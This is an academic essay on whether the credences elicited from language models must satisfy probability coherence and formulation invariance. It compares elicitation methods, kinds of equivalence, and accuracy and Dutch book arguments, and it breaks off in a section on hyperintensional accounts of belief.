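# Coherence norms for the elicited beliefs of language models

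## Credences, how they are read off a model, and kinds of equivalence

A coherence norm is a requirement on how a thinker's beliefs should fit together. For example, someone who is 80 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow should not also be 40 per cent sure that it will stay dry. Philosophers and statisticians developed these norms for people. Researchers have now begun to attribute degrees of belief to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and to use those degrees of belief to help decide when a model should decline to answer, whether its answers are honest, and what it learned in training but does not report. They therefore apply coherence norms to the models as well.

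To get a credence from a model, a researcher gives it a sentence and applies a procedure that returns a number between 0 and 1. The number often changes when the researcher rewords the claim. This may be due to a fault in the model or in the procedure, or it may not be a fault at all.

### Credence and coherence

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. It differs from a belief about chances. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing very firmly that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99 per cent chance that it is.

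The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rules for credences. Start with a set Ω of possible situations, exactly one of which is the real one. A *proposition* is a set of these situations, namely those in which some claim is true. Write Cr(A) for the credence in proposition A. The axioms of probability are then:

- Cr(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Cr(Ω) = 1.
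- Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and between them they cover every situation, so their credences have to add up to 1. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a person with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. The total is 1.05, and no probability function contains both numbers. *Coherence* is agreement of a set of credences with these axioms. It does not settle which of the two numbers is wrong: 0.75 and 0.25 would be coherent, and so would 0.10 and 0.90. (The arguments that credences ought to be coherent mostly turn on sure losses in betting or on accuracy.)

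A logical truth holds in every possible situation, so the proposition it expresses is Ω itself, and the axioms require its credence to be 1 however hard the truth is to recognise. The resulting ideal, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*, is to be certain of every logical truth and to recognise every logical consequence of what one believes.

*Formulation invariance* is the requirement that equivalent sentences receive the same credence. The axioms above do not mention sentences, so deriving this requirement from them takes an extra step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* supplies that step with what it calls the received view, on which the objects of belief are propositions and a proposition is a set of possible worlds. Let V(s) be the set of situations in which sentence s is true. If s and t are equivalent, they are true in the same situations,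 so V(s) = V(t). The credence in a sentence is the credence in the proposition it expresses, so s and t receive the same credence, Cr(V(s)) = Cr(V(t)).

This short proof depends almost entirely on the decision to attach credences to sets of situations. Someone who doubts the conclusion can reject that decision, but doing so does not easily avoid the conclusion. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) notes that some Bayesians attach credences directly to sentences and adopt axioms on which every logical truth still gets 1. Suppose s and t are logically equivalent. Then "s or not-t" is a logical truth, and s and not-t cannot both be true, so their credences add up to 1. The credences in t and not-t also add up to 1, so s and t have the same credence. The sentence-based axioms therefore give the same result for logical equivalences, but they leave more room for credences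 to differ when two sentences are equivalent in a way that logic alone does not reveal.

When a tester puts two sentences to a language model in separate conversations, the model runs two separate computations, each with its own context. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of simulations where model-driven agents revise their opinions after seeing those of their peers, observes that the probability axioms alone do not force such reports to agree. It therefore treats agreement as an added, operational requirement. In its test, the model is asked about a claim and then about the claim's exact opposite, with every probability in the prompt replaced by one minus that probability and the evidence left unchanged. The reports count as states that do not depend on wording only if the two answers sum to 1. Passing the test does not show that a model is *calibrated*, meaning that,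 for example, about 80 per cent of the claims it rates at 80 per cent turn out true.

### Four ways to get a number

An *elicited credence* is the number that a stated method yields for a sentence put to a model. We say "elicited" because nobody has established that models have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, conclude that it is plausible that models have them but the evidence is inconclusive, and that the usual techniques might miss them even if they exist. Most of their examples use the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which can also illustrate all four methods.

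**Yes against no.** A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and suppose that "yes" gets 0.60, "no" gets 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes to everything else. The normalised probability of "yes" is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

This ratio measures how far the model's prediction of the next word leans towards assent rather than denial. A fuller version, which Hofweber and colleagues defend, includes all the ways of assenting and dissenting. Keeling and Street object that even the fuller ratio ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. They add that nobody knows how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "yes" and a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into one figure.

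To get a **stated number**, a researcher asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film and records 0.75 if it writes "75%". This measures what the model writes when asked for its confidence. Because models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, the same question can produce a different number the next time.

One method takes a model's credence in an answer to be **the share of sampled answers** that match it. If a model is asked "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its elicited credence in that answer is 0.95. If it gives that answer 40 times and names Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola the other times, the credence is 0.40. This measures how consistently the model produces one answer under a given sampling procedure.

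A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations, the arrays of numbers it computes while producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are contemplating. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence, and its output measures how closely they resemble the activations for true claims in its training data, or for whatever else the training labels marked.

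The yes/no ratio needs token probabilities, which providers of leading commercial models often withhold (Terranova, Birch and Ross 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). Probes need the model's activations. An outsider testing such a model may therefore be limited to stated numbers and repeated sampling. The yes/no ratio, the stated number and the sampled share all come from the model's answers, so a model that answered against its own beliefs would distort all three. A probe might avoid this distortion, and much of the interest in probes comes from that hope.

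Some of the disagreement between methods is arithmetic. For one-word answers, the share of samples giving each answer approaches its token probability as the number of samples grows, provided the tester doesn't alter the distribution. Testers often do alter it, for example by changing the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If a model gives "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25 at temperature 1, the odds are 3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the odds 9 to 1, so about 90 samples in 100 are "yes". Raising it to 2 reduces that number to about 63. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1 with no truncation of unlikely tokens as the least arbitrary choice, since it matches the distribution the model learned in training, but they add that no one has explained why even that share should track a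 credence.

Other disagreement comes from the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They fixed each model's answer and changed only the text before it when measuring the answer's token probability. (Their score averages over the answer's tokens, so it is related to the yes/no ratio but not identical to it.) The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of answers also changed, so no simple rescaling removes the difference. Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction, and little came from the position of the answer. In a study of rewording, a gap between the numbers for two sentences may therefore have nothing to do with the sentences unless the instructions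 around them are identical.

Stated numbers look even less stable, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models (open models with up to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The rankings from the three formats should largely match if they all track one underlying confidence, but the correlations between them were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. Of 15,000 replies in the number format, 13,121 gave 90 or more, yet in 26.8 per cent of those cases the model passed when given the choice. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the credence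 is above two thirds, so a model with a credence of 0.9 that was maximising its expected score would never pass.

In the same study, stated confidence had almost no correlation with either sampling agreement or the probe's output (0.086 when pooled), while sampling and the probe agreed moderately. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other, not whether the answers were true, so sampling and the probe ought to correlate. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for a common inner state than it looks.

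It is not settled which method gives the best-calibrated credences. Terranova and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found token probabilities the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst, with sampling in between. But Kim and Kang compared stated numbers with token probabilities in 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 8 of them, which score was better calibrated depended on the context in which they read the token probability. A claim that "the model's credence is 0.75" is incomplete unless it specifies the method, and usually the prompt as well.

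### Four kinds of equivalence

"Equivalent" covers sentences that stand in quite different relations. Four pairs mark out the range.

| Kind | Sentence | Equivalent sentence | What it takes to see the equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The cup is to the right of the dog. | The dog is to the left of the cup. | Knowing the words |
| One-step logical equivalence | Paris is in France and Proust was French. | Proust was French and Paris is in France. | Knowing how "and" works |
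| Equivalence by long proof | The code of the safe is 7,919. | The code of the safe is the thousandth prime number. | A long calculation |
| Two names for one person | George Orwell is a writer. | Eric Blair is a writer. | A fact about the world |

The cup and dog example, like the Paris and Proust one, comes from Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief a method extracts. No rule of propositional logic turns "right of" into "left of", so that rewording depends on what the words mean (and on a shared point of view), whereas the two halves of an "and" sentence can be swapped whatever they mean. For most purposes the two pairs can be treated alike. Each involves an *obvious step*, a single inference or rewording that any competent speaker accepts at once. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of one sentence in a pair and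 50 per cent sure of the other would seem not to have understood them.

The thousandth prime is 7,919 in every possible situation, so "the code to the safe is 7,919" and "the code to the safe is the thousandth prime" express the same proposition, and the axioms require the same credence in both. But a person who has just heard that the code is 7,919 may reasonably have no idea that it is the thousandth prime. Elga and Rayo make the point with a story in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves, within seconds, a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours. The answer happens to be on a note nearby. It is plainly sensible for Watson to look at the note, but if his credences met the axioms, he would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking. Testing models on such problems needs some care, because a model that has memorised a list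 of primes can recall the answer without calculating it, and the test then measures recall instead of reasoning.

The boundary between obvious steps and long proofs is also less firm than it looks in the table. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so if a credence stays exactly the same across each step, it is the same at both ends of the chain. A rule that required equal credences only across obvious steps would therefore also require them for many equivalences that are not obvious.

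"George Orwell" was Eric Blair's pen name, and Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, describes a man called Tom who does not know this. Tom has a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is, and no amount of calculation would show him that they are the same man. On a standard account, sets of possible situations cannot distinguish Tom's two attitudes, because the situations in which Orwell is a writer are exactly those in which Blair is. One could let Ω contain every situation that Tom has not ruled out, including some in which Orwell and Blair are different men. The two sentences would then express different propositions, and formulation invariance would no longer apply to them. How much formulation invariance demands therefore depends on which situations count as possible, and theories that let belief distinguish equivalent sentences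 disagree about that. Today's large models have almost certainly met the fact about Orwell's name in training, so if a model gave the two sentences different credences, it would more likely be because it failed to use the fact than because it lacked it, as Tom does.

### The question in precise form

Let e(m, s) denote the credence that method m elicits for sentence s, with the surrounding prompt and settings held fixed. Formulation invariance requires that e(m, s) = e(m, t) whenever s and t are equivalent. It does not address whether two methods should agree about the same sentence. In practice, the equality also needs a margin for sampling error, because a credence estimated as a share of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.05 when the share is near one half.

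Agreement across wordings is useful only if the credences also vary with what the sentences claim. A method that returned 0.5 for every sentence would satisfy formulation invariance perfectly and be useless. Something similar happens in practice. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after adjustment for calibration, had low calibration error largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, and that it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

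How much a mismatch matters depends on what the credence is used for. A company that wants to predict what its chatbot will tell customers needs the credence for the words customers will type. If the chatbot does answer differently when customers use the name "Blair", a method that smooths out the difference will predict worse. Someone who consults a model to find out whether a claim is true needs the credences to agree, because whether the cup is to the right of the dog does not depend on the wording. Someone trying to catch a model in a lie needs to know what it believes when it speaks, possibly under the description it uses. For which of the four kinds of equivalence, which of the four methods, and which purposes should e(m, s) and e(m, t) agree?

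## Why coherence might be demanded of a language model

Suppose a model reads a muddled description of a table, and the yes/no ratio is 0.8 for "The cup is to the right of the dog" but 0.4 for "The dog is to the left of the cup". Something seems to have gone wrong, but what it is depends on why we want the two numbers to agree. People who write about language models give at least three reasons, often without separating them.

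One reason to demand coherence is that a rational thinker's credences fit together. On this view, a mismatch is the model's fault, and the model ought to revise at least one of the numbers. A second reason is that a method for measuring beliefs should give one figure for one belief. On this view, the fault lies with the yes/no ratio, and the researcher ought to repair it. The third reason goes back to Donald Davidson and David Lewis, philosophers who asked how an observer could work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Herrmann and Levinstein report that both held that nothing counts as a set of beliefs unless it is largely coherent. If so, one mismatch matters very little, but a great many would mean that the model has no beliefs about the table for the numbers to measure.

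These diagnoses lead to different repairs. Someone who blames the model will train it until its answers agree, while someone who blames the method might average the answers over several wordings and report 0.6. Averaging doesn't make the model more rational, and training might remove the difference from the model's answers but leave it in the rest of its behavior.

### Which models the norm of rationality reaches

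A toaster cannot be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues use the toaster to distinguish breaking the norms of rationality from falling outside them altogether, which they call being *arational*. They argue that some language models belong with the toaster and some with us. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
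2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on what the model's training is for.
3. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, is for matching that text.
4. Some models also get training, inputs or data whose purpose is to make them truthful.
5. A system whose states aim at truth ought to have coherent ones.

Coherence norms therefore apply to the models in step 4 and not to models with ordinary pretraining alone.

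Step 1 distinguishes belief from other ways of representing the world. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

Purely pretrained models don't satisfy steps 2 and 3, even if their internal states represent the world. Hofweber and colleagues consider a model that builds a picture of the world because the picture helps it predict text. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the false picture would serve that purpose. The text also contradicts itself, so demanding coherence would conflict with the purpose of pretraining.

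Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, illustrates this conflict with an exact example. Two authors, Ada and Ben, write equal shares of a body of text. Ada always asserts a certain claim and Ben always denies it. Ada writes 70 per cent of the formal passages and Ben writes 70 per cent of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of this text will assign the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. More text or a larger model would not close the gap, because the prediction is already as good as it can be. Dragonevskiy grants that the predictor has made no error about the text, where style is evidence of who is writing. But a user who asks informally gives no evidence against the claim.

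For step 4, Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which truth can become part of the aim. Developers can train a model towards answers that people rate highly (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*), with truthfulness among the things the raters reward. They can connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to its surroundings. Or they can pretrain it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the argument depends on what the model's states are for.

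Step 5 is short for full beliefs, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For credences it needs an argument from accuracy, and before that a definition of a model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues use the fuller version of the yes/no ratio. If as(p) is the total probability of every reply that assents to "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) the total for every reply that dissents, the credence is

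cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The definition excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because whether such replies match the model's credence is a separate question. It also doesn't require the model to assent to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p. A model that fails to do this still has credences, but the failure counts against its rationality.

Rewording is harder to treat this way. The claim p and its negation are different propositions, so their credences can conflict. But if the two sentences about the cup and the dog express one proposition, the formula gives that proposition both 0.8 and 0.4, and cr(p) has no definite value. Keeling and Street raise this problem with "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which can produce different token probabilities. Taking credences from only one of these questions would be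 arbitrary. The fixed phrase "Is it the case that" settles how to ask the question, but not how to word p. Hofweber and colleagues could attach credences to sentences and add a norm that equivalent sentences should agree, or they could average over wordings. As it stands, their definition presupposes formulation invariance, so it cannot be used to show that a model violates that invariance.

They also restrict the definition to what they call *revealed belief*, the belief that shows in a model's answers. The definition does not work for a model whose answers contradict what it believes, and they leave open whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

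Even where the norm applies, a mismatch has two possible explanations. When a model is pretrained on contradictory text and later trained for truthfulness, the two training goals conflict. Its 0.8 and 0.4 might be a lapse of rationality, or might come from learning the text well. Hofweber and colleagues want to separate these explanations by pretraining models from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence the experimenter controls. Existing models do not allow this comparison because nobody controlled their training text for consistency, and checking that much text afterwards is very hard.

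### Whether human approval gives a model the aim of truth

The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from human ratings to truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that feedback may connect a model only to what its raters believe, and they leave the matter for later work. But by their own reasoning about pretraining, a false picture of the world is not a defect in a pretrained model so long as it helps to match text. By the same standard, a false state is not a defect in a tuned model so long as it gets high ratings, which it will whenever the raters share the mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear.

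A model that matched its raters would not necessarily be coherent either. Raters might reward "George Orwell is a writer" but mark down "Eric Blair is a writer" because they have never heard Orwell's real name. Their ratings would then push the model towards different credences in the two sentences, much as Ada and Ben's text does.

A reasonable defence is that people who select training text for its truth can also go only by what they believe, and that children learn most of what they know from fallible teachers, yet we don't conclude that a child's beliefs aim only at agreement with the teacher. The purpose of training seems to depend on the instruction. It is truth if developers ask raters to check answers and reward true ones, even when raters get things wrong, but not if developers ask only which answer people prefer. Some training avoids opinion altogether, for example on mathematics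 and programming problems where a program checks the answer. The argument therefore supports a norm on models that developers have tuned for truthfulness, but not the broader claim, which Hofweber and colleagues make in their conclusion, that models tuned on human feedback meet this condition.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to step 2 because they think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A pretrained model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can answer that a state that tracks truth for this reason still lacks truth as its standard of correctness. The dispute depends on whether a belief needs a purpose or only has to play a certain role. If the role is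 enough, pretrained models may well have beliefs, but the claim that those beliefs *ought* to cohere then needs some other support.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that tuning with human feedback improved their measures of how well a model's confidence tracks correctness, but did not make that confidence coherent. Such experiments do not settle whether the coherence norm applies to language models, because one would expect the same result if the norm applies and models break it, or if it does not apply.

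### What credences of 0.8 and 0.4 cost

The accuracy argument starts from the idea that a credence is better the closer it is to 1 for a true claim and to 0 for a false one. The *Brier penalty* measures the shortfall by squaring each distance and adding the squares. If the cup is to the right of the dog, both sentences are true, and credences of 0.8 and 0.4 incur a penalty of

(1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40.

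A model might give credences of 0.8 and 0.4 to two equivalent sentences saying that a cup is on a table. Suppose the penalty for each credence is its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. If the cup is on the table, the total penalty is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If it is not, the total is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. Changing both credences to 0.6 lowers these totals to 0.32 and 0.72. The reduction is 0.08 in either case, so one can recommend the change without knowing where the cup is. In general, replacing two credences in equivalent sentences with their average reduces the total penalty by half the square of the difference between them.

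The philosopher James Joyce proved a general result of this kind in 1998, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on it for their fifth step. Any credences that break the probability axioms have a coherent alternative that is more accurate however things turn out. Under the Brier penalty, credences that satisfy the axioms have no such alternative.

Any shared credence from about 0.56 to 0.63 beats 0.8 and 0.4 whether the claim is true or false, so the argument does not single out 0.6. A shared 0.8 would have a much lower penalty if the claim is true (0.08) and a much higher one if it is false (1.28). Someone with good evidence for 0.8 should raise the other credence to match. Incoherence can still be a useful warning of error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the credence in a claim to equal a weighted average of the credences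 in it under each possible circumstance. Persistent incoherence was a sign that the models' credences were inaccurate.

The other classical argument uses bets. In the standard form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet with stake S at price qS leaves its buyer S − qS better off if the claim is true and qS worse off if it is false. Let the stake be 1, and suppose that a credence of q makes q a fair price at which to buy or sell. A bookmaker sells the model a bet on the cup sentence for 0.80 and buys from it a bet on the dog sentence for 0.40. The model's results are:

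| Bet | Both sentences true | Both sentences false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet on "The cup is to the right of the dog" at 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Sells the bet on "The dog is to the left of the cup" at 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The model loses 0.40 for certain, which makes this pair of bets a *Dutch book*. The size of such a loss can also serve as a measure of incoherence. Taken literally, the argument suits people better than models. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model cannot collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Whoever acts on the model's numbers stands to lose. The accuracy argument avoids this difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains, arguments of its type appeal only to the epistemic value of credences, not to the practical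 results of acting on them. It also fits the position of Hofweber and colleagues better, since it relies only on the aim of truth.

Both arguments assume that the two sentences are either both true or both false in every situation that counts. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, asks which situations count. Choosing an option that turns out worse is not irrational if the person had no way of knowing that it would. Pettigrew argues that it is also not always irrational to choose an option that does worse in every situation that is really possible. For example, someone who does not know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man has not ruled out a situation in which only one of them was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker. Developing an idea of Ian Hacking's, Pettigrew concludes that a sure loss shows irrationality only if it is a loss in every situation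 the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or other means.

A numerical example supports his claim. Suppose someone does not know that sentences s and t are equivalent, and thinks that s might be true while t is false. If s were true and t false, credences of 0.8 in s and 0.4 in t would incur a penalty of 0.20, while 0.6 in both would incur 0.52. The bets on s and t would gain 0.60. The recommended change is therefore no longer an improvement in every case, and the bets no longer guarantee a loss. The two credences are now coherent, because the person could give 0.4 to both sentences being true, 0.4 to s alone and 0.2 to neither. Pettigrew's example is a logic student working out whether a formula called Peirce's law is always true. The student may reasonably be unsure until the truth table is complete, even though the law holds in every logically possible situation.

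How far this excuses a model depends on the kind of equivalence. The defence is strong when recognising the equivalence takes a long calculation, as with the safe code and the thousandth prime, but weak for the cup and the dog. If a model reliably answers that those two sentences mean the same when given both, it is hard to argue that it has not ruled out one being true and the other false. The model might still fail to use that knowledge when given only one of them, and Pettigrew deliberately leaves open what it takes to rule a situation out.

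In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) argues that bets show incoherence only if they would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, an idea she takes from the usual definition of logical inconsistency. Giving different probabilities to "A and B" and "B and A" would still allow a Dutch book. The bets on the cup and the dog would not count as one, because one can reinterpret "left" and "right" so that one sentence is true and the other false. The norm therefore covers equivalences that take a long logical proof to establish but not simple rewordings like this one, which is almost the reverse of what Pettigrew's account suggests for a competent speaker. So if probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 are irrational here, Mahtani's version of the betting argument does not show it.

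Someone who uses the model's numbers has no such excuse, because they know that the sentences about the cup and the dog are equivalent and can therefore be sure of the improvement. Dragonevskiy shows that moving to the nearest coherent credences always lowers the Brier penalty by at least the squared distance moved, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. So the user can have good reason to want coherent numbers without taking a view on whether the model is irrational, or whether it has beliefs at all.

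### Coherence as a test of the measuring instrument

A bathroom scale that gives 70 kilograms when its owner faces north and 75 when the owner faces south is faulty. We can tell without knowing the owner's weight, because weight does not depend on the direction a person faces. It is harder to tell whether a method that reads a language model's credences is faulty. If a credence can itself depend on wording, different readings for two wordings might both be right.

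Matta and colleagues assign a model's confidence to classes of questions and answers with the same meaning, so paraphrases share a credence by definition. If the measured credences still differ between paraphrases, they attribute the difference to the estimator, their term for the method of measurement. When a model's numbers break a probability law, either its beliefs are incoherent or the estimator misreports them, and we cannot tell which from the violation alone. If the estimator gives consistent results across paraphrases, they attribute the incoherence to the beliefs. This reasoning is sound as long as the model's real credences are the same across paraphrases. Applied to Tom, who does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair, it would treat accurate reports of his different credences about Orwell and Blair as a measurement error.

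Passing the test can also mean very little. In the main experiment, on a Qwen reasoning model, stated confidence moved by only 0.025 on average between paraphrases, compared with 0.163 for the share of sampled answers. But stated confidence had little room to move because it was nearly always close to certainty. It was also much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

For this reason Herrmann and Levinstein make invariance part of a larger set of requirements. They are looking for a belief-like representation inside a model, meaning a pattern of activations that a probe or other decoder can read, and they propose four criteria:

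- *Accuracy.* The decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers.
- *Coherence.* The decoded credences should roughly satisfy the probability axioms and extend to combinations of sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the extracted belief unchanged.
- *Uniformity.* The same decoder should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
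- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs, when it computes its output.

Each criterion covers for a weakness in another. Accuracy needs sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and on such sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online. Coherence can be tested without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a credence that it is even and a credence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence by itself lets in too much, however, because "most Westerners believe it" might also behave much like truth across a set of test sentences. (Early probes failed even so, on sentences with "not" in them.)

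The criterion of use directly concerns whether a representation affects the model's output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

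The same sort of test could help explain the readings of 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose the model has to give directions to the cup. If it gives the same directions whether the request says "left" or "right", the two readings probably reflect a fault in the method, and averaging them is a sensible fix. If its directions change with the wording as the readings do, the method has detected something that guides the model, and an average of 0.6 would not describe the model under either wording. We can't distinguish these two cases by rewording a sentence and checking only whether the reading changes.

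Keeling and Street's doubt goes further, because even a stable and accurate reading might not measure a credence. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, because many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, and by the same reasoning it could give matching numbers for paraphrases by imitating a consistent one. Probes do not remove the doubt. Keeling and Street observe that a probe could predict truth better than chance by detecting something like a desire, if the model's desires correlated with the truth. The doubt matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a model is sincere, though someone who wants only a reliable number can ignore it.

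### Coherence as a precondition for having beliefs

That doubt assumes that a credence is a real inner state, which a method may or may not measure correctly. Keeling and Street call this view mentalism and think it is what researchers have in mind. The view associated with Davidson and Lewis ties belief more closely to evidence. An observer interprets a creature by finding beliefs and desires that fit its behaviour, and has to assume a good deal of coherence to get started. Herrmann and Levinstein summarise Davidson as holding that a "belief" that fits with nothing else would not be a belief.

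Lewis's version is more forgiving of particular errors. He held that we should attribute to someone even the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. On this view, the kind of text a language model learned from might excuse a good deal of sensitivity to wording.

Coherence, as a precondition for having beliefs, is a matter of degree. Perfect coherence would be an absurd standard, since no human meets it. The important question is whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behavior. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models it studies, but finds that approximate coherence is enough to keep the formal theory of belief useful.

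Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision. They tried to explain all 16 answers by a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the strongest models, a number inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The method worked much less well for weak models.

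Some questions posed the same decision in different terms. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points or lost one. Someone who maximises expected value would treat all three alike. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting the bet, but the strongest showed hardly any such effect.

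These results support attributing beliefs to strong models in decisions of this kind, against Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier scepticism about identifying stable beliefs from behaviour alone. They provide less evidence about formulation invariance, because Smolin and Wilder varied the wording of the decision, not that of the claim. Their main analysis also allowed each question its own threshold, so a model that always demanded better odds for a bet would still be easy to predict. Similarly, a model that always gave lower credence to sentences with "left" than to sentences with "right" could satisfy a precondition of predictability but still fail the paraphrase test and lose money to the bookmaker.

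The norms that Hofweber and colleagues defend apply to beliefs that one thinker holds at one time, so applying them to a language model also requires deciding who the thinker is. Testers usually put the two sentences to a model in separate conversations, and Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs can diverge even on the same question. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers of 0.8 in one conversation and 0.4 in another conflict within one mind if the believer is the model as a whole, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree and neither need be incoherent.

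## Accounts of belief that separate equivalent sentences

Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 conflict only if they are credences in the same thing. On the standard view, that thing is a set of possible situations, and the two sentences in each of the four example pairs correspond to the same set. Many philosophers think the objects of belief are more fine-grained than sets of possible situations. If they are right, a thinker could give equivalent sentences different credences without being incoherent. Philosophers call an attitude *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish claims that are true in exactly the same possible situations.

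The accounts below disagree about how finely to divide beliefs. Some give equivalent sentences different contents but still require the same credence in both, so adopting a finer theory of belief does not automatically make different credences acceptable.

### Frege's puzzle and its version for credences

Hesperus is an old name for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery in astronomy. If a name contributed only the object it stands for to a belief, the two sentences would express the same belief, and nobody could accept one while doubting the other.

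Mahtani (2024), in *The objects of credence*, extends the point to degrees of belief. A person's credence that Hesperus is bright can differ from their credence that Phosphorus is bright, so credence claims are *opaque*, meaning that their truth depends on which name we use. Mahtani supports this with considerations about betting and choice, omniscience, and *conditionalization*, the rule that on learning E, one's new credence in a hypothesis should equal one's earlier credence in it given E. To illustrate the betting consideration, suppose Tom does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair. He might pay 80 pence for a bet that returns a pound if Orwell is a writer, but refuse to pay 20 pence for the same bet on Blair.

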